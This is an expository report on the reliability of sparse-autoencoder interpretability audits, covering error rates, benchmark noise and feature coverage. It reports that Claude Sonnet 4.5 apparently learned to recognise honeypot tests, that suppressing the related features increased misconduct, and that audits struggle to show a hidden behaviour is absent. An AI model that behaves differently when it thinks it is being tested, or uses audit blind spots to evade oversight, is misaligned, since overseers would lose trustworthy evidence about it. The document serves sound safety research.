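# The reliability of interpretability evidence from sparse autoencoders: error rates, coverage and standards of proof

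## What a feature-based audit claims, and how it can be wrong

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word) it processes. The SAE rewrites such a list as a few active entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry, or *latent*, tends to become active on texts that have something in common, such as a programming language or expressions of doubt. Someone who wants to know what a model is representing can look up which latents are active and read their descriptions.

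Developers now try using sparse autoencoder (SAE) features to examine new models. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, named SAE features among the practical tools it used to investigate Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that interpretability analyses indicate a later model, Claude Mythos 5, is aware that certain reckless actions are transgressive while it engages in them. A conclusion like this comes from a *feature-based audit* when it rests on which latents fire and how people have described them. Such audits can go wrong in several different ways, and an error that invalidates a claim that something is present in the model may not affect a claim that something is absent, or the reverse.

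### Why auditors do not simply read neurons

An auditor looks for *features*, which are properties that the model itself represents, whether or not any one neuron corresponds to them. Sometimes a single neuron does. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites neurons in image models that respond to curves. Such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes a neuron that may respond to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and an auditor learns very little from seeing it fire.

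The superposition hypothesis offers an explanation for the muddle. It holds that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, by giving each feature a direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap slightly. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at exact right angles, but the number grows exponentially with $n$ if the angles need only be nearly right. The price is interference. If feature $i$ has strength $x_i$ and a direction $w_i$ of length one, then reading it off the hidden state $h$ gives

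$$\langle w_i, h\rangle = x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} \langle w_i, w_j\rangle\, x_j ,$$

where the sum is cross-talk from whatever other features are active. If only a few features are active at once, most terms of the sum are zero and the cross-talk stays small.

Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in opposite pairs, and at 90% it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon have a cosine of about 0.31, so a fully active feature adds nearly a third of its strength to each neighbour's reading, which a later nonlinear step has to remove.

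It is unsettled whether large language models do the same. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over from their toy models to real networks. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, their survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class superposition as a hypothesis. They point out that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are no more features than neurons, and that methods designed to undo superposition can return interpretable features where there is none. In an audit, a readable dictionary is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the model is organised the way the dictionary suggests.

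### The autoencoder

An SAE takes the hypothesis as a working assumption and tries to pull the overlapping directions apart. Write $x$ for an activation vector of $d$ numbers. In the notation of Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, the encoder computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

and the decoder rebuilds the activation as

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

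The vector $z$ has one entry per latent. The number of latents is the dictionary's *width*, usually several times $d$. One SAE that Chanin tests, built for the small open model Gemma-2-2b, has about 65,000 latents. The function $\sigma$ sets most entries of $z$ to zero, and *L0* is the average number of nonzero entries per token. Each latent has two parts, a rule for when it fires (in the encoder) and a direction it adds to the reconstruction (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$). Training can get either part right and the other wrong.

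The classic training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1 .$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises total activity, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second relative to the first. Designers would prefer to penalise the number of active latents, but they use total activity instead because the gradient of a count is zero almost everywhere and so provides no signal for training. They also usually fix the decoder columns at length one. Otherwise the SAE could shrink every entry of $z$, lengthen the columns to compensate, and lower the penalty without becoming any sparser.

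Later designs mostly change where the zeros come from:

- ReLU with an L1 penalty, the original, sets negative values to zero. The penalty also shrinks the values that survive, so a latent can read low on a feature that is plainly there.
- TopK keeps the $k$ largest values on each token and zeroes the rest.
- BatchTopK spreads the same budget over a batch of tokens, so that some get more than $k$ latents and some fewer. Once trained, it uses a fixed threshold instead.
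- JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent and passes values above it unshrunk.
- Matryoshka SAEs nest small dictionaries inside larger ones and train each to reconstruct the activations on its own.

An auditor needs to know which autoencoder design was used, because the design determines what a zero activation means. Under TopK with $k = 50$, a latent that ranks fifty-first on a token is set to exactly zero, the same value it would have if the feature were absent.

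None of these losses contains a term for meaning. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a review of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) stress that training optimises reconstruction and sparsity, and that recovering a specified structure is a separate matter. Zhao suggests treating an SAE as a proposal of features that still need semantic and causal validation.

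The technique descends from sparse coding, which neuroscientists and signal-processing researchers developed in the 1990s. Two papers applied it to language models in 2023: *Towards Monosemanticity*, by Trenton Bricken and colleagues, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, by Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues. Both used small models, and Barez and colleagues credit them with showing that a latent is more likely than a neuron to be about one thing. By mid-2024 researchers had applied the method to models with billions of parameters.

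### One audit sentence and its links

In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* described an internal feature, labelled "fake or suspicious content", that grew more active on honeypot prompts (scenarios that tempt a model into misconduct) over the course of training. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* said more plainly that the model appeared to learn how to recognise a set-up. At least seven things have to be true before an auditor can go from the activity of an SAE latent to a claim like "the model represents that it is being tested".

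The feature has to exist in the model, but nobody has a settled definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They leaned towards the third but did not commit to it. An audit can err here by imposing a concept on the model. "Being tested" is the auditor's category, and the model may instead have something coarser, such as "this text looks artificial", or several finer things, or a structure that no single direction captures.

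The dictionary must also contain a usable latent for the feature. *Coverage* is the share of the model's features that have such a latent, and a feature without one is in a coverage gap.

The latent must also fire when the feature is present and stay inactive otherwise. It can miss cases or raise false alarms. Some misses are systematic. In *absorption*, a general latent fails to fire in some cases because a more specific latent covers them instead. In *hedging*, a latent mixes features that tend to occur together because the dictionary has too few latents.

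The audit's claim depends on the latent's label being correct. A language model usually writes the label from the texts on which the latent fires most strongly, so the label may fit those texts but misdescribe the weaker firings. Even a correct label can be too broad to support the claim. For example, "fake or suspicious content" could cover phishing emails and forged invoices as well as safety tests.

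Retraining the SAE from different random starting weights should produce the latent again. If it doesn't, the latent may be an artefact of one run.

A search through 65,000 latents for one whose activation rises on test prompts will find a few that rise by chance, and a language model told to label them will generally produce labels anyway. An audit's result therefore has to be better than a *null baseline*, which is the result of repeating the same procedure with random or untrained components.

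Finally, the model has to use the feature, since a network can carry information that never affects its output. To examine this in Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic sampled ten responses to each of 100 honeypot prompts and checked how well four features distinguished between the 1,000 transcripts. The features only modestly separated transcripts where the model said it suspected a test from those where it didn't, and Anthropic noted that they might just encode what the model had already written. Among transcripts where the model voiced no suspicion, the features were weak but better-than-chance predictors of whether it behaved well. Suppressing features of this kind made misconduct more frequent, which is better evidence that the model uses them than any correlation.

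Only the existence of the feature and, on a strict reading, its use are part of what the sentence means. Barez and colleagues adopt the strict reading by defining a feature as one whose activation is causally relevant to the concept as well as predictive of it. The other five links concern the instrument. If a latent vanishes on retraining, the model may still represent being tested, but the auditor has lost a reason to believe it. An auditor who is 90% sure of each of the seven links, with independent errors, should be only about 48% sure that all of them hold. Real errors are surely not independent, so this figure is not an estimate of an audit's reliability, but it does show why an audit is less reliable than its best link.

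### Presence claims and absence claims

"The model represents X" is a *presence claim*. "The model does not represent X" is an *absence claim*, and it leans on different links.

| Error | Effect on a presence claim | Effect on an absence claim |
|---|---|---|
| Imposed concept | The latent tracks something near X | The model may hold the same information in another form |
| Coverage gap | None, once the auditor has a latent for X | Fatal: no latent could have fired |
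| Missed cases | X looks rarer than it is | Silence counts for less |
| False alarms | The flagged cases may not contain X | Mostly extra work |
| Wrong label | The latent is for something else | The latent for X may be firing under another name |
| Unstable latent | The finding may belong to one run | Another run might have had the latent |
| Chance result | The finding may be luck | A search no better than chance also comes back empty |
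| Unused information | X is there but idle | Removing one latent may leave other routes to X |

The absence column is the worrying one, because people most want to use a model's internals to show that something is absent. Barez and colleagues list verifying that a capability is absent among the tasks that most need mechanistic methods, arguing that behavioural tests can only confirm presence. But Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that an inactive latent does not necessarily mean the information is absent, since training may have split a concept over several latents or let a specialised one absorb it.

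*AuditBench* (2026), which compares auditing techniques on models with hidden behaviours, gives an automated auditor a tool that lists SAE features. The tool runs the target model on 50 prompts, reads a single layer, and keeps the 50 strongest features at each token. A second language model then removes features that look merely syntactic, and the pipeline drops token positions whose features do not form a coherent cluster. These steps are sensible for finding leads, but they make it hard to claim that a behaviour has no trace in the model, because any stage could have lost the trace. The prompts might not evoke it, it might rank below the top 50, its label might look syntactic, or it might be active at a position whose features do not cluster.

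### Error rates, and what a rare concept does to them

We can measure how reliably a latent's firing or silence indicates whether a concept is present if we know where the concept actually occurs. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial data, in which the true features are known. It treats each latent as a yes-or-no classifier for the true feature it best matches, and counts any value above zero as a firing. In a real language model the true features are unknown, as Chanin says, so auditors have to rely on texts in which people or other models have marked the concept.

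Every text then falls into one of four groups: true positives (TP, concept present and latent fires), false negatives (FN, present but silent), false positives (FP, absent but fires) and true negatives (TN, absent and silent). The rates follow:

- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of texts containing the concept on which the latent fires. The remainder is the miss rate.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of firings on which the concept is really there.
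- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of texts without the concept on which the latent fires anyway.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either ingredient is low.

Courts that ask whether a forensic method has a known error rate want numbers such as its recall and false positive rate. But these two rates do not determine precision, which also depends on how common the concept is.

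Suppose a concept occurs in 1 of every 10,000 texts, and a latent for it has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. Among a million texts, 100 contain the concept, and the latent flags 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, or about 9,999 texts. Only 90 of the roughly 10,089 flagged texts contain the concept, so precision is about 0.9% and F1 is about 0.018.

On a test set of 1,000 texts, half of which contain the concept, the same latent flags 450 of the 500 texts with the concept and 5 of the 500 without it. Its precision is 98.9% and its F1 is 0.94. An auditor scanning ordinary traffic for something rare can therefore infer almost nothing from a balanced test score about what share of the alarms will be genuine. For even half of the alarms to be genuine in the million-text case, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 11,000.

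This is harder still because SAEs work token by token, while an auditor may ask about whole texts. If a latent fires wrongly on one token in 100,000 and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag about 1% of thousand-token texts. A very low error rate per token can therefore become the mediocre rate in the example when counted per text.

The same calculation applies when the latent does not fire. In the example, a firing multiplies the odds that the concept is present by 90 (90% divided by 1%), while the absence of a firing divides them by about ten (99% divided by 10%). The factor of ten assumes that the dictionary has a working latent for the concept. If the auditor is only 80% sure of that, the effective recall drops to 72% and the factor falls to about three and a half. Scanning more texts does not recover the loss, because a missing latent cannot fire on any of them.

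## Tests on artificial data with known features, and the reliability of benchmark scores

The error rates in that example were invented. Nobody knows a language model's true features, so researchers who want to measure real error rates use artificial data. They choose the features, generate activations from them, and train an SAE on the activations alone. They can then compare the features the SAE learned with the ones they chose.

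### How SynthSAEBench-16k makes its data

Experiments of this kind have typically used fewer than ten features, often firing independently of one another. David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso built *SynthSAEBench* to resemble a real model more closely. Their standard data source, SynthSAEBench-16k, has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, as many dimensions as the small language model Pythia-160m has.

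Every feature has a fixed direction and a fixed firing rate. The directions start out random, and a short optimisation pushes them slightly apart, but with 21 features per dimension they still overlap. The average feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour. The firing rates range from 40% of samples down to 0.05% and follow a Zipf distribution, in which a few features are very common and most are rare.

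The generator then makes each activation in four steps:

1. It draws one normally distributed random number per feature, with mild correlations between them. A feature fires if its number exceeds a threshold, which the generator sets so that the feature fires at its intended rate.
2. It gives each firing feature a strength $c_i$, averaging about 5 for the commonest features and 4 for the rarest, with some random variation.
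3. It imposes a hierarchy. There are 128 trees, and each has a root feature with four children, sixteen grandchildren and sixty-four great-grandchildren, which makes 10,880 features in all. A child can fire only if its parent fires, and at most one of four siblings can fire at a time. This imitates concepts such as "animal", "dog" and "poodle": every poodle is a dog, and no poodle is a husky. The other 5,504 features stand outside the trees.
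4. It multiplies each direction $d_i$ by its strength and adds everything up, together with a constant offset $b$:

$$a = \sum_i c_i\, d_i + b .$$

Samples have 34 active features on average. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training SAEs with 4,096 latents on this data, a quarter of the number of features, because they expect SAEs for language models also to have fewer latents than the models have true features. Training on 200 million samples takes 15 to 20 minutes on one high-end processor, so they were able to repeat every experiment with five random seeds.

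### One score for directions and one for firings

Because an SAE can get a latent's direction right and its firing rule wrong, or the reverse, there are two scores. (GT stands for ground truth.)

*GT-MCC* measures whether the directions match. An algorithm pairs each latent with a different true feature so as to make the total similarity as high as possible, and the score is the average absolute cosine between the paired directions:

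$$\text{GT-MCC} = \frac{1}{4096}\sum_{(i,j)\ \text{paired}} |w_j^\top d_i| ,$$

where $w_j$ is the decoder column of latent $j$, scaled to length one. MCC is short for "mean correlation coefficient", though the quantity is a cosine.

*GT-F1* measures how closely the latents' firings match those of the true features. It is the average F1 score across all latents, with each latent treated as a detector of the true feature it resembles most.

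Even a worthless dictionary scores above zero on GT-MCC, because a latent pointing in a random direction would have a cosine of roughly 0.15 with the nearest of the 16,384 features. Both scores average over latents rather than features, so an SAE with a perfect 1.0 on each would still have no latent for 12,288 of the features, a coverage of 25%.

A latent can score higher on GT-MCC than on F1, or the reverse. Suppose that a feature occurs in 1% of samples, and that a latent has exactly the right direction but too low a threshold, so it fires on all of those samples and on 3% of the others. It contributes a perfect 1.0 to GT-MCC, but its precision is about 25% and its F1 about 0.40. Now suppose that another latent fires exactly when the "poodle" feature is present, but its decoder column is a mixture, 0.8 of "poodle" and 0.6 of "dog". Training can favour such mixtures because "dog" is always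 present when "poodle" is. This latent's F1 is 1.0, but its cosine with "poodle" is only 0.8.

*Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that, in general, recovering a feature's direction does not imply recovering its activation pattern, or vice versa. The two coincide only under special conditions, such as when a single feature dominates the events in question. The paper also attributes the merging and splitting of features to the training objective itself, which suggests that more data alone would not prevent them.

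According to *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* (International Conference on Learning Representations, 2026), an SAE can have the correct dictionary and reproduce every activation exactly but still be wrong about which features were active and how strongly. This can happen because, with 16,384 possible features and 768 dimensions, infinitely many combinations of feature strengths add up to the same activation, and only the assumption that few features are active can single one out. An ordinary SAE encoder has to find that combination in a single step, by taking weighted sums and applying a threshold.

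In the synthetic experiments of *Beyond SAEs* (2026), encoders did not fully recover the features' true strengths, even in settings where the dictionary was good. Recovery of both the dictionary and the strengths depended heavily on the size of the dictionary and on how much the features differed in frequency. It was generally high when the dictionary was small and the frequencies did not differ too much.

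GT-F1 matters most to an auditor who reads firings, since a latent with an excellent direction can still fail to fire on the texts that matter. Averages also hide how many latents are usable. An average of 0.8 could mean that every latent scores 0.8, or that four in five score 1 and the rest score 0. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) avoids this problem by counting how many features are recovered. It treats a feature's direction as recovered only if some latent has a cosine of at least 0.9 with it, and its activation pattern as recovered only if some latent reaches an F1 of at least 0.8 after the experimenters have tuned that latent's threshold.

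### What five architectures recovered

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs at L0 values from 15 to 45. Matryoshka SAEs had the best scores on both directions and firings, although they reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but scored poorly on directions and firings. BatchTopK and JumpReLU fell in between. JumpReLU did slightly worse than BatchTopK at high L0, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could not explain why. When they repeated the comparison with deeper trees, the order was the same, and the original L1 design did badly on every measure.

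The best SAEs reached an average F1 of about 0.88. If precision and recall were equal, about one in eight of a latent's firings would be false, and it would miss about one in eight occurrences of its feature. Chanin later trained 35 SAEs on the same data, and their GT-MCC, which compares directions, ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A cosine of 0.79 corresponds to an angle of about 38 degrees.

The activations contained the information needed to detect the features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained logistic-regression probes (simple classifiers that learn from labelled examples) on the same activations for the 4,096 most common features, and the probes reached an average F1 of 0.974. A probe is a weighted sum with a threshold, the same form as one row of an ordinary SAE's encoder, so the encoder's form cannot explain most of the SAEs' shortfall. However, the probes had labels and a separately tuned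 threshold for each feature, whereas any SAE activation above zero counted as a firing. Some of the gap may come from that zero threshold, and an auditor with labelled examples could close that part of the gap by raising the threshold.

Raising an SAE's L0 increased recall and reduced precision, because latents also fire on weaker evidence when more of them can be active at once. In Chanin's 35 SAEs, GT-F1 fell steadily as L0 rose for four of the five designs, and peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 30 for Matryoshka. GT-MCC stayed level or rose gently, because a latent that fires too often can still have the right direction. A low L0 is therefore better for claiming that a feature is present, because a firing is more likely to be correct, and a high L0 is better for claiming that it is absent, because the latent is less likely to miss it. An auditor using a ready-made SAE has to accept the balance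 between precision and recall that its makers chose.

### Better reconstruction without the true features

The Matching Pursuit SAE scores best on the measure that training optimises. It has no separate encoder. It finds the latent whose direction accounts for the largest part of the activation, subtracts that part, and repeats the process on what is left, for $k$ steps in total.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the features the same. Fewer dimensions force the directions to overlap more. Four of the designs reconstructed activations less accurately as overlap increased. The fifth, Matching Pursuit, reconstructed them more accurately, but its scores for directions and firings fell. This is probably because combinations of wrong directions can add up to nearly the right activation when directions crowd together, and a step-by-step search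 is good at finding such combinations.

Other artificial tests also show that reconstruction is a poor guide to whether an SAE has recovered the features. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), SAEs trained on data with 256 features could reconstruct it with very low error, but only a small minority of the features had their own latent. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes a synthetic test in which three SAE designs explained about 70% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features.

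The evidence on encoders is less clear. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a more expressive encoder has more ways to overfit, which would explain why the simple linear encoder has been so hard to beat. But *Beyond SAEs* presents a method, ConSDL, that also uses more computation per sample, because it solves a sparse-coding problem for each activation during training. The paper reports near-perfect recovery of feature directions and strengths in all 16 of its artificial settings, so extra computation per sample need not lead to overfitting. However, the two results come from different data, and ConSDL's success in these settings does not guarantee success on SynthSAEBench-16k, let alone on a language model.

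### How favourable the test is

An SAE has advantages on this artificial data that it would lack in a real model. Every feature is a single direction, as the design of an SAE assumes. No feature is very rare by an auditor's standards. The rarest fires about once in 2,000 samples, so 200 million training samples contain about 100,000 examples of it. The experimenters also use the known features to match each latent to its feature, whereas an auditor has to rely on a label.

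The data also contains no features that occupy a curved surface or several dimensions at once, although there is evidence that language models have some. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do not know how many features a real model has, how strongly they correlate or how deep their hierarchies go, and they warn of "unknown unknowns" that nobody has thought to simulate. Some of their choices about the data affect the scores. When they made firing strengths vary much more, F1 fell for every design, because a weak firing then looks much like interference from other features.

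Although the test is easier in most respects, it probably has more interference between features than the largest language models do. An overlap of 0.15 is about what one would expect from a billion features in a model the size of Gemma-2-2b, and the largest models have far more dimensions. The figure of 0.88 is therefore not a strict upper limit for SAEs on language models.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is the design and training of SAEs, not the hypothesis that features are linear directions. This conclusion is stronger than their experiment supports. The experiment shows that SAEs would fall short even if the hypothesis were true, but the hypothesis could also be false, in which case an SAE on a real model would have both problems.

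### SAEBench and its metrics

On real models, developers have to judge SAEs by indirect scores. Most take them from SAEBench, a suite that Adam Karvonen and colleagues released in 2025. In May 2026 Chanin audited the six SAEBench metrics that aim to measure overall quality:

- *Sparse probing* trains a classifier to recognise a concept, such as a language or a profession, from only $k$ latents, and reports its accuracy. It draws on five datasets.
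- *sae-probes* does the same on 113 classification tasks and tunes the classifier more carefully.
- *Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) trains a deliberately biased classifier, for instance on data in which every doctor is male. It then switches off the $N$ latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
- *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) switches off the $N$ latents that matter most to a classifier for one class, and measures how much more this classifier suffers than the classifiers for related classes.
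- *Autointerp* has one language model label a latent and a second one predict from the label where the latent fires.
- *RAVEL* manipulates latents to change one attribute of an entity, such as the country of a city, and checks that other attributes stay as they were.

These measures are appealing because they can all be used without knowing the true features. However, they might measure something other than how well an autoencoder recovers those features, or measure very little at all.

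### Noise in the scores

Chanin began by running each metric five times on the same SAE, a 65,000-latent one for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b from the public collection Gemma Scope. Only the random seed of the evaluation changed, so any spread in the results is noise in the metric. The *coefficient of variation* (CV) expresses this spread as the standard deviation divided by the mean. From the standard deviation $s$, Chanin also derived the smallest gap between two SAEs, each scored once, that a 95% test would accept as real:

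$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\, s .$$

| Metric | Mean score | CV | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, "disentangle" score | 0.706 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.3% | 0.012 |
| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| RAVEL, "cause" score | 0.676 | 2.8% | 0.075 |
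| TPP, top 500 latents | 0.345 | 2.8% | 0.039 |
| SCR, top 10 latents | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, top 500 latents | 0.351 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| TPP, top 50 latents | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |

TPP is even less reliable at its standard setting of ten latents, where the average score is 0.025 and the CV is 39%. The same formula gives a minimum difference of about 0.04, so a competing SAE would have to score more than two and a half times as high for a single comparison to be evidence of a real difference.

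Averaging several runs per SAE lowers the threshold, though by less than the audit indicates. Chanin puts it at roughly $1.6\,s$ for three runs and $1.0\,s$ for five, but the audit's formula, $t_{0.025,\,2S-2}\; s\sqrt{2/S}$ for $S$ runs, gives about $2.3\,s$ and $1.5\,s$.

A benchmark score can be stable and still not measure whether the SAE's decoder is right. Chanin shuffled the decoder of a smaller Gemma Scope SAE, so that each latent kept its firing rule but received another latent's direction. Sparse probing went from 0.858 to 0.857, and the sae-probes and autointerp scores did not change. TPP and SCR dropped to about zero, and RAVEL's "disentangle" score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. Sparse probing, sae-probes and autointerp therefore don't measure whether a latent's direction is right. Damaging the encoder does change their scores, though an SAE with random weights still scored 0.745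 on sae-probes, compared with 0.881 for the real one.

### Scores that fall as training proceeds

If training improves an SAE, a good metric should rise during training. Chanin tested several metrics this way by training four SAEs, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, on 1.5 billion tokens each and scoring them at 28 checkpoints. Sparse probing, sae-probes, autointerp and RAVEL's "disentangle" score rose for every SAE. TPP rose with ten or fewer latents switched off, but declined for all four SAEs with 50 or more. SCR also declined for all four with 50 or more, and for both BatchTopK SAEs at its standard setting of ten.

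The decline in SCR and TPP scores could mean that training makes an SAE worse in one respect. A concept that one latent handled early in training may later be divided among several, so switching off a fixed number of latents removes less of it. But SCR and TPP would then be measuring only that respect, whereas people use them to measure overall quality.

The four SAEs in this test differed a great deal, but developers more often compare similar ones. Chanin therefore also trained four Matryoshka variants that differed in a single setting, each from three random starts. For each of 34 scores, Chanin divided the variation into parts due to the variant, the random start, and fluctuation between checkpoints. The variant accounted for more than 20% of the variation in only seven scores. Noise alone would produce a share that large less than once in a thousand times.

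Four of the seven come from SAEBench's group of core reconstruction measures, such as mean squared error. The results on artificial data give little reason to rely on those four. The other three are sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five, and RAVEL's "disentangle" score. Even for sae-probes with one latent, the variant explained only 27% of the variation. For ordinary sparse probing with one latent, the variant explained 5% and the random start explained 71%.

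On nine of the 34 scores, a different SAE came first for each of the three random starts. Choosing winners at random would produce this result about 38% of the time, or on around thirteen of the 34 scores. The nine cases still show that a single comparison is weak evidence. The metrics also agreed much less when the SAEs were similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.44 for the four very different SAEs and 0.08 for the four variants.

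### Scores against the known truth

Chanin's last test returns to SynthSAEBench-16k. Chanin built artificial versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP, applied them to the 35 SAEs, and calculated the rank correlation between each score and the two measures of truth. Autointerp and RAVEL had to sit this out, since they need real language. (Chanin is also the lead author of the artificial data, so this is not an independent check.)

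| Metric, on features within the SAE's reach | Correlation with GT-MCC | Correlation with GT-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | +0.70 | +0.31 |
| Sparse probing, 4 latents | +0.76 | +0.46 |
| Sparse probing, 16 latents | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| TPP, top 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, top 500 | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR, top 10 | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR, top 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

SCR looks reasonable at its standard setting, but it ranked a perfect SAE, which Chanin built from the true directions and true firings, below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. On three variants of the artificial data, SCR's correlation with GT-MCC ranged from +0.90 to −0.10. Each of these figures is based on five SAEs and one random seed, so the exact values are uncertain. Still, a metric whose results depend this much on how often features fire is hard to use on a model where that frequency is unknown. At large $N$ the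 correlation is negative, which also weakens the argument that SCR declines during training because SAE quality really declines.

Oddly, TPP tracked GT-MCC better when Chanin tested it on rare features for which the SAEs were not expected to have latents. The TPP score therefore probably reflects some mixing of features.

Sparse probing performs best, and Chanin recommends reporting it, preferably in the sae-probes version. Its weakness is that SAEs of different quality can all score near the maximum. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE recognised single features with more than 99% accuracy, while GT-MCC varied from 0.56 to 0.79. A classifier that can combine 16 latents can be accurate even if no single latent matches the feature well. The test sets are also balanced, so high accuracy on them does not rule out poor precision on a rare concept.

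The GT-F1 column is more troubling for an audit. Among the 35 trained SAEs, Chanin reports no correlation above +0.52 between a benchmark and the accuracy of firings, and several are negative. Some correlations are higher when Chanin adds three deliberately damaged SAEs and the perfect one, up to +0.70 for SCR, but telling a trained SAE from a damaged one is easier than ranking trained ones. Chanin explains the sparse probing result by saying that the classifier learns its own threshold, so it does not penalise a latent for firing too often. An auditor who reads off which latents are active has no learned threshold to correct for the extra firings. A good SAEBench score is therefore weak evidence about the precision or recall of any particular latent, and the auditor has to measure those directly on texts in which someone has marked the concept.

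## Coverage of rare features

An auditor can measure a latent's recall only if the dictionary contains the latent. SAEs for language models, like those trained on artificial data, probably have too few latents to represent every feature, and the features without a latent are mostly rare ones. This is a problem for auditors because the behaviour they are looking for may hardly ever appear in ordinary text.

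### Why frequent features get latents first

The training loss is an average over tokens, so a feature affects it in proportion to how often the feature occurs. Suppose that a feature is active on a share $p$ of tokens, always with strength $c$, and that its direction does not overlap with any other. Without a latent, each occurrence adds $c^2$ to the squared error. With a latent, under the classic loss with sparsity weight $\lambda$, the best value for the latent is $c - \lambda/2$, and the average saving per token is

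$$p\,\left(c - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2 .$$

If the SAE has only $m$ latents, the loss is lowest when they represent the $m$ features that reduce it most. If all features are equally strong, these are the $m$ most frequent ones.

Capturing a feature that appears on one token in 100 lowers the loss 10,000 times as much as capturing an equally strong feature that appears on one token in a million. An extra latent that improves the reconstruction of the common feature by 0.01% therefore lowers the loss as much as a latent that captures all of the rare one.

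*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* proves a more general result, which it calls the recovery principle. Sort the features from most to least frequent, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of the frequencies of all features after the $m$-th. An SAE with $m$ latents is certain to recover feature $i$ if

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m),$$

where the constant $C$ depends on how close a match one demands but not on $m$. The proof assumes that the features really are sparse directions, that each feature sometimes occurs without any given other, and that training comes close to the best possible loss at the right sparsity.

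The guarantee is weak for rare features. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature falls off as $i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ above 1, the number of features covered grows as $m^{1-1/\alpha}$, where $m$ is the dictionary width. For $\alpha = 2$, a dictionary 100 times as wide covers only 10 times as many features. For $\alpha = 1$ (Zipf's law), the tail is so heavy that the guarantee covers almost no features until the dictionary is almost as large as the full list of features. SAEs in the paper's simulations recovered far more features than the theorem guarantees, so these figures are lower bounds.

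Sparse autoencoders can recover rare features when they have enough latents. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports an F1 of about 0.95 for the least frequent quarter of features on SynthSAEBench, using a dictionary with one latent for every true feature. But even the rarest feature there appeared roughly 25,000 times in the 50 million training samples, and many features of a language model must be far rarer. Nobody knows how many latents would be enough for a language model.

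### The completeness test on Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known measurement of coverage in a commercial model is in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024). Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model, and checked whether the SAEs had dedicated latents for concepts the model had learned. They gave the model a short prompt, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents most active on the last token. Sonnet described what each latent responds to, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept. For Feynman, "mid-20th century physicists" was too broad to count, but a description that added "especially Richard Feynman" barely passed.

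Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked and name tens of streets in many of them, but even the widest SAE had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

Templeton and colleagues investigated what determined whether a concept had a latent. They took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the SAEs' training data. Frequently mentioned elements almost always had a latent, while rarely mentioned ones did not. In all four categories, concepts became more likely than not to have a latent at about the same frequency, which was consistently slightly below one divided by the number of live latents (those that still fire at the end of training).

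| Latents in the SAE | Share dead | Live latents | Frequency for an even chance of a latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | about 1 million | a little under once per million tokens |
| 4.2 million | 35% | about 2.7 million | a little under once per 2.7 million |
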